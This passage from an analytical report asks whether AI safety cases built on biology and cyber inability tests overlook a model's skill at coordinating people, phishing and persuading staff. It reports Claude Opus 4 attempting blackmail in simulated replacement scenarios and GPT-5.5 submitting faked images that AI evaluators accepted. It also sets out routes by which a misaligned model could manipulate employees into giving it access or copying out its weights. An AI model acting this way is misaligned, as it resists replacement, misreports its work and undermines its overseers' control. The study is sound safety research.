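*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test, built from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Each AI agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

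In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). The agents' software and budgets changed between rounds, so better models don't account for all of the rise. In July, for example, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the other models $50. In November Anthropic reported improvements in coding, reasoning and vision for Claude Fable 5.2, so the best score may well be higher by now.

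This is fast progress at finishing whole projects, but it is weak evidence that agents can direct people. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking with the client and jobs that require a team, and they give project management as an example of the latter. The client had also decided what to make before the agent began. The early agents usually failed because of poor quality (46% of their submissions), missing parts (36%) or corrupted files (18%). These failures don't show much about whether the agents could plan.

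The July round contains a small example of coordination. One agent did the work while another reviewed it as a demanding client would and sent it back with a list of faults, until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. Both agents were software, so the example doesn't test coordinating people, who may miss work or go to the police.

The same round showed that AI has difficulty recognizing bad work, a weakness that would matter to any AI manager. When the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, tried replacing the human evaluators with AI, the AI evaluators put GPT-5.5's success rate at almost three times its true level. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the model itself could tell they were fake.

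Even the newest models have trouble with ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Agents that hire and manage people

Some companies have let AI agents run small businesses, which requires dealing with people. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic thought Claude came close to success but failed in curious ways. Anthropic's partner in the project was Andon Labs, a startup that had created Vending-Bench, which tests whether a model can manage a business sensibly over a long period. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Agents chose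 the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs to restock the machines.

These agents served customers but had no staff, and customers sometimes manipulated them. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* recalls that *Wall Street Journal* reporters got one to give away its entire stock. An agent organizing a crime would also have to deal with people who want something from it, and one this easy to manipulate would soon lose control of its accomplices.

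In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a company credit card, internet access and a $100,000 budget, and told it to open a shop in San Francisco, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna designed the shop, chose the goods, found painters on Yelp and hired two full-time workers. The company then started a café in Stockholm under another agent, Mona. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers without human help.

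So AI agents can already recruit people for ordinary paid work, but they have had more trouble managing those people. dev.ua's *AI opened a store for $100,000, then panicked* reports that nobody turned up to work at Luna's shop on one occasion. In August Luna fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* says Andon Labs thought a human manager would probably have acted sooner.

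In *The First Human Fired by AI* (Pirate Wires, 2026), one employee with an AI manager called the work "the easiest job I've ever had". Ynetnews reports that other workers described having an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting". Neither reaction resembles the devotion that kept Aum's members at work.

The businesses had mixed results. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) was enthusiastic about the Stockholm café in May, but Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cites a reporter who in September found Luna's shop without customers and losing money fast.

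The trials are also easier than secret work in one important respect, because Andon Labs backed the agents. Its founders signed the San Francisco lease, and the company is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. Very few workers were involved, and they were doing a harmless job for a real firm. Success here suggests that an agent could handle routine errands, such as hiring someone to collect equipment or rent a room, if someone gave it money and a believable business. It doesn't show that an agent could keep together a large group whose members risk prison.

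### Games and crisis simulations

AI planning has been superhuman in strategy games for years. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* mentions the video game StarCraft II and poker as narrow areas of such success. Neither game requires managing people, since StarCraft units always obey and a poker player has only opponents. The paper also suggests testing language models in simulated auctions and a simulated online shop. These tests would measure planning under competition or over many steps, but they wouldn't require the model to manage anyone either.

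The board game Diplomacy is much closer to coordination. Seven players negotiate in private, form alliances and then move at the same time, so each can break a promise. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. It combined a fairly small language model with a separate planning program, and nobody would expect it to pass a test of virology or hacking.

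Cicero is therefore good evidence that skill at coordinating with people can exist without dangerous technical knowledge. It is weaker evidence about crime, because the other players had chosen to negotiate and risked only losing a game. Unlike a real conspirator, Cicero also knew all the rules and could see the whole board.

Crisis simulations, in which language models play the leaders of rival states, mainly show which moves the models choose and how readily they escalate. The simulated armies and ministries normally carry out every order, so a model could do well in such an exercise and still be unable to persuade a few reluctant people to attend a meeting.

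### Can a planner do without expertise?

An obvious objection is that a planner who doesn't understand the work will plan it badly. For example, Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. If a model makes mistakes like these when running a café, a model that fails virology tests should make much worse ones when planning how to grow a pathogen.

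But the baristas noticed the mistakes. Skilled workers can correct a planner's mistakes if they know what the plan is for and are willing to speak up. A persuaded chemist could do the same, so the planner's ignorance matters less when its recruits are experts who know the purpose. It matters more when they don't know the purpose, or when failure is harder to see than an exploding egg. A model that knew no biology could easily miss such a failure, as Aum did with its botulinum toxin.

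The egg mistake is also weak evidence that Mona lacked specialist knowledge. Any modern language model can correctly answer whether cooking an egg requires heat. Mona failed to connect the need for heat with the café's equipment, which is a problem of planning and synthesis. Later models could stop making such mistakes without learning any more biology, and a biology test would not detect the improvement.

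The chain of steps that Sandberg and Nelson use gives a rough idea of how much better planning helps. A weak actor who passes each of six steps half the time completes the chain 1.6% of the time. If better planning raises the success rate at every step to 60%, the actor completes the chain 4.7% of the time, about three times as often. Now suppose one of the six steps is growing a pathogen, which the actor manages only 1% of the time regardless of planning. The same improvement in the other five steps then raises the chance of completing the chain from 0.03% to 0.08%.

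The reply is therefore mostly right about biological weapons when nobody in the group can do the hard step, because the chance of success remains tiny even after planning multiplies it. The reply is much less convincing when someone in the group can already do that step, or when no step is especially hard, as with false messages timed for an evening of peak electricity demand. In these cases, a good organizer could make a large difference using only the kind of knowledge that anyone can look up.

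### Do autonomy tests fill the gap?

A defender would also be partly right to say that developers don't need biology tests to measure planning, because they have general tests of autonomy. METR's tasks and the Remote Labor Index would probably reveal a model that can keep a long project going, and Vending-Bench would reveal one that loses track of its own decisions. But a developer who relies on these tests would need to add a separate claim about autonomy to the safety case, with its own threshold, because the argument would no longer rest on technical inability in biology, chemistry or cyber attack.

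These tests measure the risk from a misaligned model better than the risk from a malicious human user. A model acting alone has to remember its plan, notice setbacks and continue for weeks, while a human leader can do all of that and ask the model for advice. Luna forgot its own policy, but a human boss given the same advice could have kept a written copy in view. A model that fails every test of unaided work might still be good at comparing options, drafting instructions or spotting conflicts within a plan. To rule this out, a developer would have to compare groups of people organizing a harmless project with and without the model.

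The order in which abilities have appeared gives the defender some support. OpenAI treated both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High capability in biology and chemistry in 2025, as a precaution. Mazeika and colleagues found that the same two systems completed only 1.3% and 1.7% of freelance projects, so the technical warning came well before the models could do most professional work from start to finish. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 3.7, the shopkeeper in Project Vend, to be below its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and the model was not a reliable manager either. These cases fit the correlational version of the reduction argument. However, many of the freelance failures involved images and broken files, so the scores may understate the models' planning ability.

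That order would no longer hold if a developer erased only the hazardous knowledge from a capable model. The model would fail the biology tests but could still run a project for someone who had already recruited a biologist.

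## Do cyber evaluations already cover social engineering?

An intruder who can't break into a computer network may still get in through social engineering, which means gaining access to a system or building by manipulating the people who guard or use it. An employee might open a harmful link that gives the intruder initial access to the network. A help desk might reset a password for someone posing as a colleague, or a manager might approve a request for wider access. A receptionist might let a supposed contractor into a building that holds machines with no internet connection. A model can't enter the building itself, but it could phone the receptionist to say that a visitor is coming.

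The main published cyber evaluations test the model only against software and give it no people to deceive. A cyber inability claim based on them therefore doesn't cover social engineering, even if a defender of the reduction argument could call it part of hacking.

### How often intruders go through people

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches between October 2024 and November 2025. It found a human element in 62% of them, up from 60% a year earlier. That figure overstates the role of manipulation, because it also counts plain mistakes, such as sending a document to the wrong person. How the intruder first got in is a better measure:

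| First way in | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw in software | 31% |
| Phishing (a deceptive message, usually with a link or attachment) | 16% |
| Abusing passwords or other credentials | 13% |
| Pretexting (winning trust with an invented story, often by phone) | 6% |

Phishing and pretexting together account for 22%, and some of the abused passwords probably came from earlier deception. Attackers therefore often get in through manipulation, although software flaws are now more common. They are also moving from email to the phone. In Verizon's data on simulated attacks, voice calls and text messages had a median success rate 40% higher than email. An IBM study of 602 breached organizations, reported in ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, found voice or text-message phishing in 17% of attacks. Another 13% involved other social engineering,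 such as impersonating help desk staff. Attacks of either kind cost the victim a little over $5 million on average.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) cites the $100 million breach of the casino company MGM as an example of an attack that relied on people. According to press reports, the intruders phoned the help desk in September 2023 and posed as an employee. They then locked the company's machines with ransomware from another criminal group. A convincing phone call got them in, but to do the damage they also needed software and people who knew how to use it.

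### How well AI does it

In 2024, Heiding and colleagues tested spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person, on 101 people who had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". Most were recruited around universities. An AI tool searched the web for each person's work and interests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email to match. Of the people who received these emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The share was 56% for AI emails that a human had adjusted and 12% for an ordinary spam message.

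Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the AI emails could plausibly be from about a third to almost three-quarters. The comparison with experts is also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. An expert who researched every target might have done better, but few attackers could afford that much skilled labor, and the AI did the research almost for free.

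Other experiments have tested different people and settings. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared human-written and AI-written emails sent to about 9,000 university employees. Hoxhunt, which sells anti-phishing training, sent simulated attacks to its customers' staff and published the results in *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025*. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people spent a week chatting with two partners, a human and an AI posing as human, and each partner then asked them to do something.

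| Study | What people did | Human attacker | AI attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | Clicked a link | 54% | 54% |
| *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, emails on a timely subject | Clicked a link | 9.8% | 17.6% |
| The same emails | Entered data | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| Hoxhunt, March 2025 | Failed a simulated attack | 2.25% | 2.78% |
| Heiding and Lermen | Clicked at least one link | Not tested | 11% |
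| *Love, Lies, and Language Models* | Did what the partner asked | 18% | 46% |

Success rates differ much more between studies than between human and AI attackers. Students who expect marketing emails click far more often than employees whose company trains them to be suspicious. The subject of the message matters too. When the university emails used a common phishing theme instead of a timely one, only 3 of 444 people clicked, whoever had written them.

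Clicking a link also doesn't necessarily let an intruder in. The AI's timely emails got nearly twice as many clicks as the human ones (40 against 22, from groups of almost equal size), but only three more of their recipients went on to enter data. The week-long chat study found the largest gap in favor of AI, but it had only 22 participants, so the gap amounts to about six people. It still matters because it is the only one of these experiments that gave the attacker time to build trust.

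Hoxhunt's figures suggest that AI has become better at fooling employees relative to human attackers. In March 2023, human attackers fooled 4.2% of employees and the AI fooled 2.9%. They were almost level by November 2024, and the AI was ahead by March 2025. Hoxhunt sells protection against this threat, so it has an interest in the result, but its simulations were much larger than the academic experiments.

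A success rate of 2 or 3% is enough against a large organization. If an intruder needs only one of 100 employees to fall for an email, and each independently has a 2.78% chance of doing so (the AI's rate), the intruder succeeds about 94% of the time. At the human attackers' rate of 2.25%, the figure is 90%. The AI's slightly better emails therefore hardly change the result, and its uplift comes mainly from lower cost.

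Research on phone calls suggests the same. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, played or showed scam calls to 4,100 American adults. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply, rising to 36% in a scenario about a relative in distress. The best AI voices rated about as well as human ones. The researchers estimate that human callers on American wages would lose money on such scams, while several of the AI systems could make a profit. They conclude that the main risk at present is cheap automation rather than superhuman persuasion.

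Those answers were hypothetical, as in much of the newest work. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that people rated AI-written emails as less suspicious than archived real phishing emails, especially when the AI had personalized them well. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) tested how much workplace detail makes a message convincing, but its participants knew they were judging phishing, and the paper warns that intending to click is not the same as clicking. Neither study shows how often such emails would get an attacker into a company.

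### Do the tests include anyone to deceive?

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which the UK government's AI Security Institute helped to write, is the most detailed public model of a cyber inability claim. In the template, the developer lists "risk models", each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. Spear phishing is one of the methods named, but the only worked example is an attacker with some technical background who uses the AI to find and exploit software flaws in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks for that example are two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, which have no human target.

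Goemans and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete, and a developer could add a second branch for phishing. Their reasoning arguably requires one, because they tell developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. A model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with anything harder. Writing a persuasive email is probably easier for a language model than finding an unknown flaw in a power company's software. If so, a model that fails at the software task could still succeed at the email.

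The template has a related problem in how it measures uplift. It ranks attackers by skill and resources, from a "non-technical novice" up to a well-resourced state, and counts uplift only when the AI raises someone to the level of a higher-ranked attacker. Its example of a novice is "a disgruntled worker", who ranks lowest on skill and money but may already have a password, a badge and the trust of colleagues. A model that turned a contented worker into a disgruntled one would add an attacker with inside access without raising anyone's rank. The ranking would also miss a model that let the same attackers send a thousand times as many emails. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this last gap and call for a broader account of uplift that includes the number and scale of attacks.

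Google DeepMind came closer to including people. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing. They then tested a model on 50 capture-the-flag challenges. Their list of the techniques covered includes several ways of delivering an attack, such as planting harmful code on a website, but none involves persuading a person. They therefore did not directly measure how well the model can phish, although they recognized phishing as a major threat.

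Cyber ranges are more realistic than single exercises because the model attacks a whole simulated company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, a range the AI Security Institute has used, as a chain of 32 steps that ends with stealing data from a protected database. The steps include stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine, but the description mentions no simulated employees. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight networks with 156 machines for *AgentCyberRange* and state that they do not evaluate phishing or social engineering.

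OpenAI's 2025 framework mentions social engineering under Long-range Autonomy, a research category with no threshold, but not in its cyber thresholds. The definition of Long-range Autonomy includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed". The High threshold for cybersecurity concerns automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and use of software flaws. "Whole operations" could include any phishing an operation needs, but a model that was excellent at phishing and poor at everything else would not reach the threshold.

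OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document, leaves the same gap. Its three cyber tiers describe technical attacks. Its separate category for harmful manipulation mainly covers influence operations and elections, and has no defined tiers. A model that tricks a help desk into resetting a password doesn't fit well in either category.

Testing such a model would be difficult but possible. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), an AI system phoned volunteers playing company staff, who held invented information, some of it public and some confidential. The researchers gave four groups progressively stronger warnings about revealing information to strangers. The results might not carry over to real employees, because role-players have no job to lose, but the design shows that a safe proxy task can include people.

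### When does an intruder still need technical skill?

Even if cyber tests ignore social engineering, a technical inability claim could still cover much of the risk, because getting in is often only the start of an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 5% chance of finding a software flaw that lets it in and a 20% chance of completing the attack from there, so it succeeds 1% of the time. If deceived employees let it in half the time, it succeeds 10% of the time without being any better at hacking. But if its chance of completing the attack once inside is only 1 in 1,000, its overall chance of success is 1 in 2,000 even when employees let it in half the time.

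Liu and colleagues found that the later stages are hard even for strong models. The best system they tested, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, solved 31.7% of the tasks that involved spreading through a company's network. In one task that every system failed, the attacker had to break into an internal wiki, find a password there, use it to read the source code of another application, and find and exploit a flaw in that code. The systems broke into the wiki but didn't search it properly for the password.

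An employee with access to the source code could have skipped the first half of that task, but somebody would still have had to find a flaw to complete the second. The reduction argument therefore holds for attacks like this one, as long as only the model can supply the missing skill.

Attackers can often get the technical tools from someone else. The MGM intruders reportedly used another group's ransomware. Verizon found that the malicious software attackers developed with AI mostly did things existing programs could already do, with a median of 55 known examples for the same function. A person who can buy or copy the tools needs less technical help from a model than a capture-the-flag test implies.

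A skilled user may need no technical help. At utilities such as power and water companies, Verizon found espionage among the motives in 71% of breaches, which suggests that well-organized groups already want to get in. If such a group has good hackers but too few people who can write or speak fluently to the target's staff, a model could do the writing and speaking. We could then learn almost nothing from the model's hacking score about how much it helps the group.

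The evidence also counts against the correlational version of the argument, in which technical tests give warning before a model becomes dangerously persuasive. In 2024 a model's phishing already matched human experts' click rate, but models of about that generation were poor hackers. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges in Rodriguez and colleagues' tests, and only one of the 12 hardest. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as cybersecurity. Skill at phishing therefore arrived before dangerous skill at hacking. A cyber inability claim made today probably concerns a model at least as fluent as those of 2024.

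### When access replaces the exploit

The reduction fails most clearly when the persuaded person can do the harm with their ordinary permissions. An accountant can send money, an engineer can copy confidential files, and a control room operator can change a setting. The AI doesn't have to find a software flaw or break a defense, because the system is following the instructions of an authorized user, who may believe that the request came from a manager. The same is true of staff at AI companies.

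Employers have ways to limit what one person can do, and deliberate insider attacks seem uncommon in some important sectors. Verizon attributes only 3% of breaches at utilities to insiders. In public administration the share is 44%, but much of that comes from misdirected letters and emails. But these figures are a poor guide to how many employees an outsider could deceive, because a breach that begins with a phishing email is normally attributed to the outsider.

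The known losses are also smaller than the harms most safety cases address. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, and the MGM breach cost a tenth of that dollar amount. This somewhat supports the quantitative version of the reduction argument, that persuasion adds little to the risk of catastrophe. But casinos and ordinary businesses hold mostly money and data. The same deception at a hospital or a chemical plant could do a different kind of damage, and how much would depend on what a single employee there can do.

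Many organizations require two people to approve a dangerous action. If a model had a 1 in 10 chance of deceiving each of them independently, it would deceive both 1 time in 100. If the second person usually trusts the first and signs without checking, the chance of deceiving both is close to 1 in 10. A capture-the-flag exercise can't measure how often the second person checks.

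## Does persuasion change the resources that other inability claims hold fixed?

Anthropic treats Claude Sonnet 4 as too weak in biology to need its stronger safeguards. In one trial, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those without the model averaged 25%, and those with an unrestricted version averaged 42%. That is 1.7 times as high, well below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that models like this one add little catastrophic risk "even if fully accessible" to attackers.

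The trial shows what people with certain skills could plan in two days with the model's help. It doesn't show how they would have done if the model had helped them win over a virologist, who could then have corrected the plan.

Written out in full, every inability claim has the form "this model, with resources R, cannot do harm H", where R includes the user's skill, helpers, money, equipment and access. The fixed-resource assumption is that R stays as specified in the test or threshold. If the model can enlarge R by persuading people to contribute, the claim holds only for the resources it started with.

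Let p(R) be the chance that an attacker with the model and resources R succeeds. A test can show that p(R₀) is low, where R₀ is the resources the attacker starts with. A safety case needs p(R) to be low for every R that the attacker could reach from R₀ with the model's help. The test is enough only if R can't grow much, or if a larger R wouldn't make success more likely.

### Which attackers the thresholds describe

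Developers describe R most clearly in their thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. These thresholds appear in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and OpenAI's 2025 framework, which OpenAI still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

| Threshold | Attacker | What the model would have to do |
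|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Help create a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can do all the work through connected equipment | Help develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make one without human help |
| Google, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Help enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
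| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon and use it |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Replace a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |

A model that helped experts make a known weapon, but couldn't help novices or develop anything new, would reach neither of OpenAI's two thresholds. In its later governance framework, OpenAI puts a model that "lowers barriers to experts" in the lowest of three tiers. This is reasonable if experts rarely want to make weapons and the model can't change that.

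Google doesn't say how much money or skill "low to medium" resources means. It accepts the risk from any model below all of its thresholds, because such a model shouldn't be able to contribute much to severe harm. It also relies on attackers' limited resources when it recommends how well to guard a model's weights, since the people who would gain most from the model probably couldn't steal it. An attacker who persuaded an employee to help might need fewer resources to steal the weights. However, the recommended security level may include background checks and a team that looks for insider threats.

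Only Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons mentions recruitment. It concerns work that would otherwise require "recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists", where the small number is perhaps hundreds of people. A model could instead help a team recruit one of these specialists to do the work, but it would not reach the threshold as written because it would not have substituted for anyone's expertise.

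Anthropic's February version was broader, covering any model that could significantly help such teams create or obtain novel weapons, which arguably included help with recruitment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts substitution for scarce experts as the main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario.

### Three true claims and a false conclusion

Suppose a developer truthfully makes three claims about a model:

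- It doesn't help novices make a known weapon.
- It makes experts three times as likely to succeed, but experts who want to make a weapon are extremely rare.
- It is good at recruiting experts, but recruitment doesn't teach anyone to make a weapon.

The developer concludes that the model doesn't make novices more dangerous, and this is false. Say that a novice working alone succeeds 1 time in 10,000, with or without the model. An expert succeeds 2% of the time without the model and 6% with it. A novice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of recruiting an expert unaided, and the model raises this to 1 in 50. These figures are invented, but they show how the claims interact:

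| What the model contributes | Successes per 100,000 attempts started by novices |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 |
| Technical help for experts | 16 |
| Help with recruitment | 50 |
| Both | 130 |

The model makes an attempt about 11 times as likely to succeed, yet a trial that gave it to novices working alone would find no uplift. Even a model with no technical skill, the case that matters most for the reduction argument, would make success about four times as likely through recruitment alone.

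The result depends heavily on how good the model is at recruiting, which a biology test doesn't measure. If the model raised the chance of recruiting an expert to only 1 in 500, recruitment alone would increase the number of successes from 12 to 14. If the weapon needed three experts, each with an independent 1 in 50 chance of joining, the novice would assemble the team only once in 125,000 attempts.

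There is some evidence that a model can help experts without reaching the thresholds. Specialists who tested Claude Opus 4.6 generally agreed that it was a useful "force multiplier" for the speed and breadth of research, but found that it didn't consistently produce new biological insights. Anthropic judged it below the threshold for novel weapons. Some skilled users also have worrying projects. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support weapons development. These scientists were already using Claude, so their case isn't evidence that a model can recruit anyone.

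OpenAI once had a threshold that came closer to the claim about recruitment. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes OpenAI's first framework, under which a model reached the Critical level for persuasion only if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. That threshold was far too high for this purpose, since the model in the example fails to recruit an expert 98% of the time.

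### Money, labor, credentials and computing power

Money is the easiest resource to redirect. AI has already outperformed professional canvassers at raising real donations, and a small group that raised millions of dollars would have more than a typical novice's resources. If the group lied about how it spends the money, people who thought they were donating to a charity could fund a weapon without knowing it.

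OpenAI does study whether a model can acquire resources, but its definitions fit this case poorly. It places this ability in a research category for models that survive and copy themselves. The definition covers only severe harm that a model can cause without also using its tracked abilities in areas such as biology and cyber attack. It would therefore exclude a model that raised money for a weapon and then helped to design it. In the governance framework, OpenAI gives acquiring resources as an example of the top tier for loss of control. That tier describes a model that outperforms the most expert humans at most complex projects, but ordinary fraudsters raise money with much less ability.

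Skilled labor affects how well safeguards work as well as the chance of success. Anthropic expects that a non-expert making a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it focuses on preventing sustained bypasses of its safeguards. A recruited expert might need only a few answers, which would be harder to block or notice.

AI can also reduce the labor that an attack requires. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes AI helping cyber attackers work faster and against more targets "with fewer resources". An attacker could therefore need fewer helpers and also find them easier to persuade.

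Credentials give a person access that money alone may not buy. A university biologist can order materials that a supplier would refuse to send to a stranger. Some people also have permission to use AI models without the usual restrictions. In February 2026, Anthropic allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from the filters that block dangerous biology, and a few hundred other people had exemptions too. Anthropic thought it unlikely but not implausible that an attacker would exploit one of these customers, for example by stealing an access key. An attacker could also persuade an exempt employee to ask the questions.

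The assumption matters especially for nuclear weapons, because developers expect most attackers to be stopped by a lack of materials rather than a lack of knowledge. OpenAI names fissile material and specialized equipment among the barriers. The case that a model is safe therefore depends much less on its lack of knowledge about weapons physics than on the people who guard the material. An attacker would probably have to persuade many of these people to get enough for a bomb, so persuading one would achieve little.

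Computing power is different from the other resources because it can make the model more capable. Suppose a model finds a working attack on some software in 1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, someone with enough computing power to run 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help with software because a computer can quickly check whether each attack works, but an attacker can't check 100 pathogen designs so easily.

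An attacker who has a model's weights can also use more computing power to undo the developer's precautions. Anthropic left some hazardous data out of Claude Opus 4.6's training, but thinks a sophisticated attacker could plausibly reverse the effect by training the model further. Together, an employee who leaks the weights and a donor who pays for the computers could give the model knowledge it lacked when the developer tested it.

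### Persuading the people who control the model

R also includes the restrictions on the model itself. A developer may test the model without internet access, limit how long it can work, or deny it access to the company's servers, and employees can change any of these restrictions.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that an AI company's employees are a target distinct from its software. A misaligned model working inside the company talks to staff every day. If it persuades someone to give it wider access or copy its weights out, it doesn't have to find a flaw in the security system. The paper therefore gives manipulation its own branch in a safety case, next to cyber attack, under the claim that the model will not get its weights out of the company.

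A model might get an employee's help by blackmailing them with embarrassing information, or by promising an ambitious employee a large future reward. An employee might also become an advocate for the model because they sincerely believe it can suffer and deserves more freedom. Or a model could gain influence gradually. If it had done useful safety research, it could ask for more access to do it faster, and researchers who trusted its record might agree.

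These methods are harder to detect than an attack on software because bad advice can look like ordinary help. They may also be harder to reverse, since a company can fix a flaw in its code more easily than it can restore its staff's caution after a year of persuasive arguments that the safety rules are excessive.

There is still little evidence that models can do this. The paper cites a test in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of simulated scenarios where it faced replacement, but the test doesn't show that a real engineer would have given in. In 2025 the paper described models as probably incapable of a sustained campaign against real people.

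Current safety documents only partly cover the problem. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists eight pathways to catastrophe, which Mowshowitz reproduces. They include a model escaping from the company or running an unauthorized copy inside it. The list has no separate pathway for persuading employees, although a persuaded employee could help with several of them. Anthropic also said in February that most attackers would find it difficult to steal its most protected weights, but made an exception for "sophisticated insiders" and state-backed attackers.

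Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with employees who might misuse a dangerous model. But an employee who thinks giving the model more access will help safety research could pass the background checks. Access restrictions would still help, because they limit what any one employee can do.

Relaxing a model's restrictions weakens only some inability claims. If a developer has met Clymer and colleagues' strict standard, which already assumes published weights and no safeguards, an employee who switches off a filter doesn't weaken the claim. Claims are at risk if they rest on a weaker test, in which the model had little computing power or no access to tools that an employee could provide.

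### When the replies succeed

One reply is that resources gained through persuasion arrive slowly and visibly, and can be lost. Banks can freeze accounts, employers can cancel passwords, and recruits can change their minds. Google gives a similar reason for not recommending costlier security against manipulative models, citing the "lower velocity" of the harm and the possibility of social defenses.

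The reply succeeds when the attacker needs the resource for a long time and somebody is watching. If others have a 10% chance each month of noticing a secret laboratory, they have a 47% chance of finding it within six months. If the monthly chance is 30%, the six-month chance is 88%. But nobody can take back a copied set of weights or a method that a chemist has explained. And if the weapon takes many months to make, a few weeks of recruiting hardly slow the project down.

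Companies also don't always notice when a restriction has disappeared. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse. According to a report on Webull, the company fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. Nobody had persuaded Anthropic's staff to remove the filters, but the lapse is still a reason to doubt that a company would quickly notice a change that a persuaded employee was trying to hide.

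Another reply is that money rarely buys tacit knowledge. Aum Shinrikyo had a billion dollars and still failed to produce a working biological weapon. Anthropic notes that experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, but the reply is probably right where success depends on a team that has worked together for years. It is much weaker where the attacker can hire one person who already has the skill, or buy a finished product such as ransomware. An attacker who pays for more computing power doesn't need any new skill either.

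Defenders can also say that careful tests already assume generous resources. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a program with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top universities. If such a program fails even with the model's help, it matters little that the model could have raised the money or recruited the PhDs.

Whether this reply works depends on what the test measures. Suppose a team of experts succeeds 20% of the time both with and without the model. The model would pass a test of uplift because it doesn't improve the team's chances. But if the model also recruited the team for a leader who had no chance alone, it raised that leader's chance of success from zero to 20%. A test that gives the team generous resources therefore has to show that the team fails even with the model's help, not just that the model adds nothing to what the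 team can do.

In at least one relevant test, Anthropic asked people with PhD-level expertise to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, then counted the critical failures in their work. The average was 5.6 in the test of Claude Opus 4.6, well above the 1.8 that Anthropic required to rule out the danger. This suggests that recruiting a few such experts would not have been enough for this task, although the test covered only one virus and a protocol on paper.

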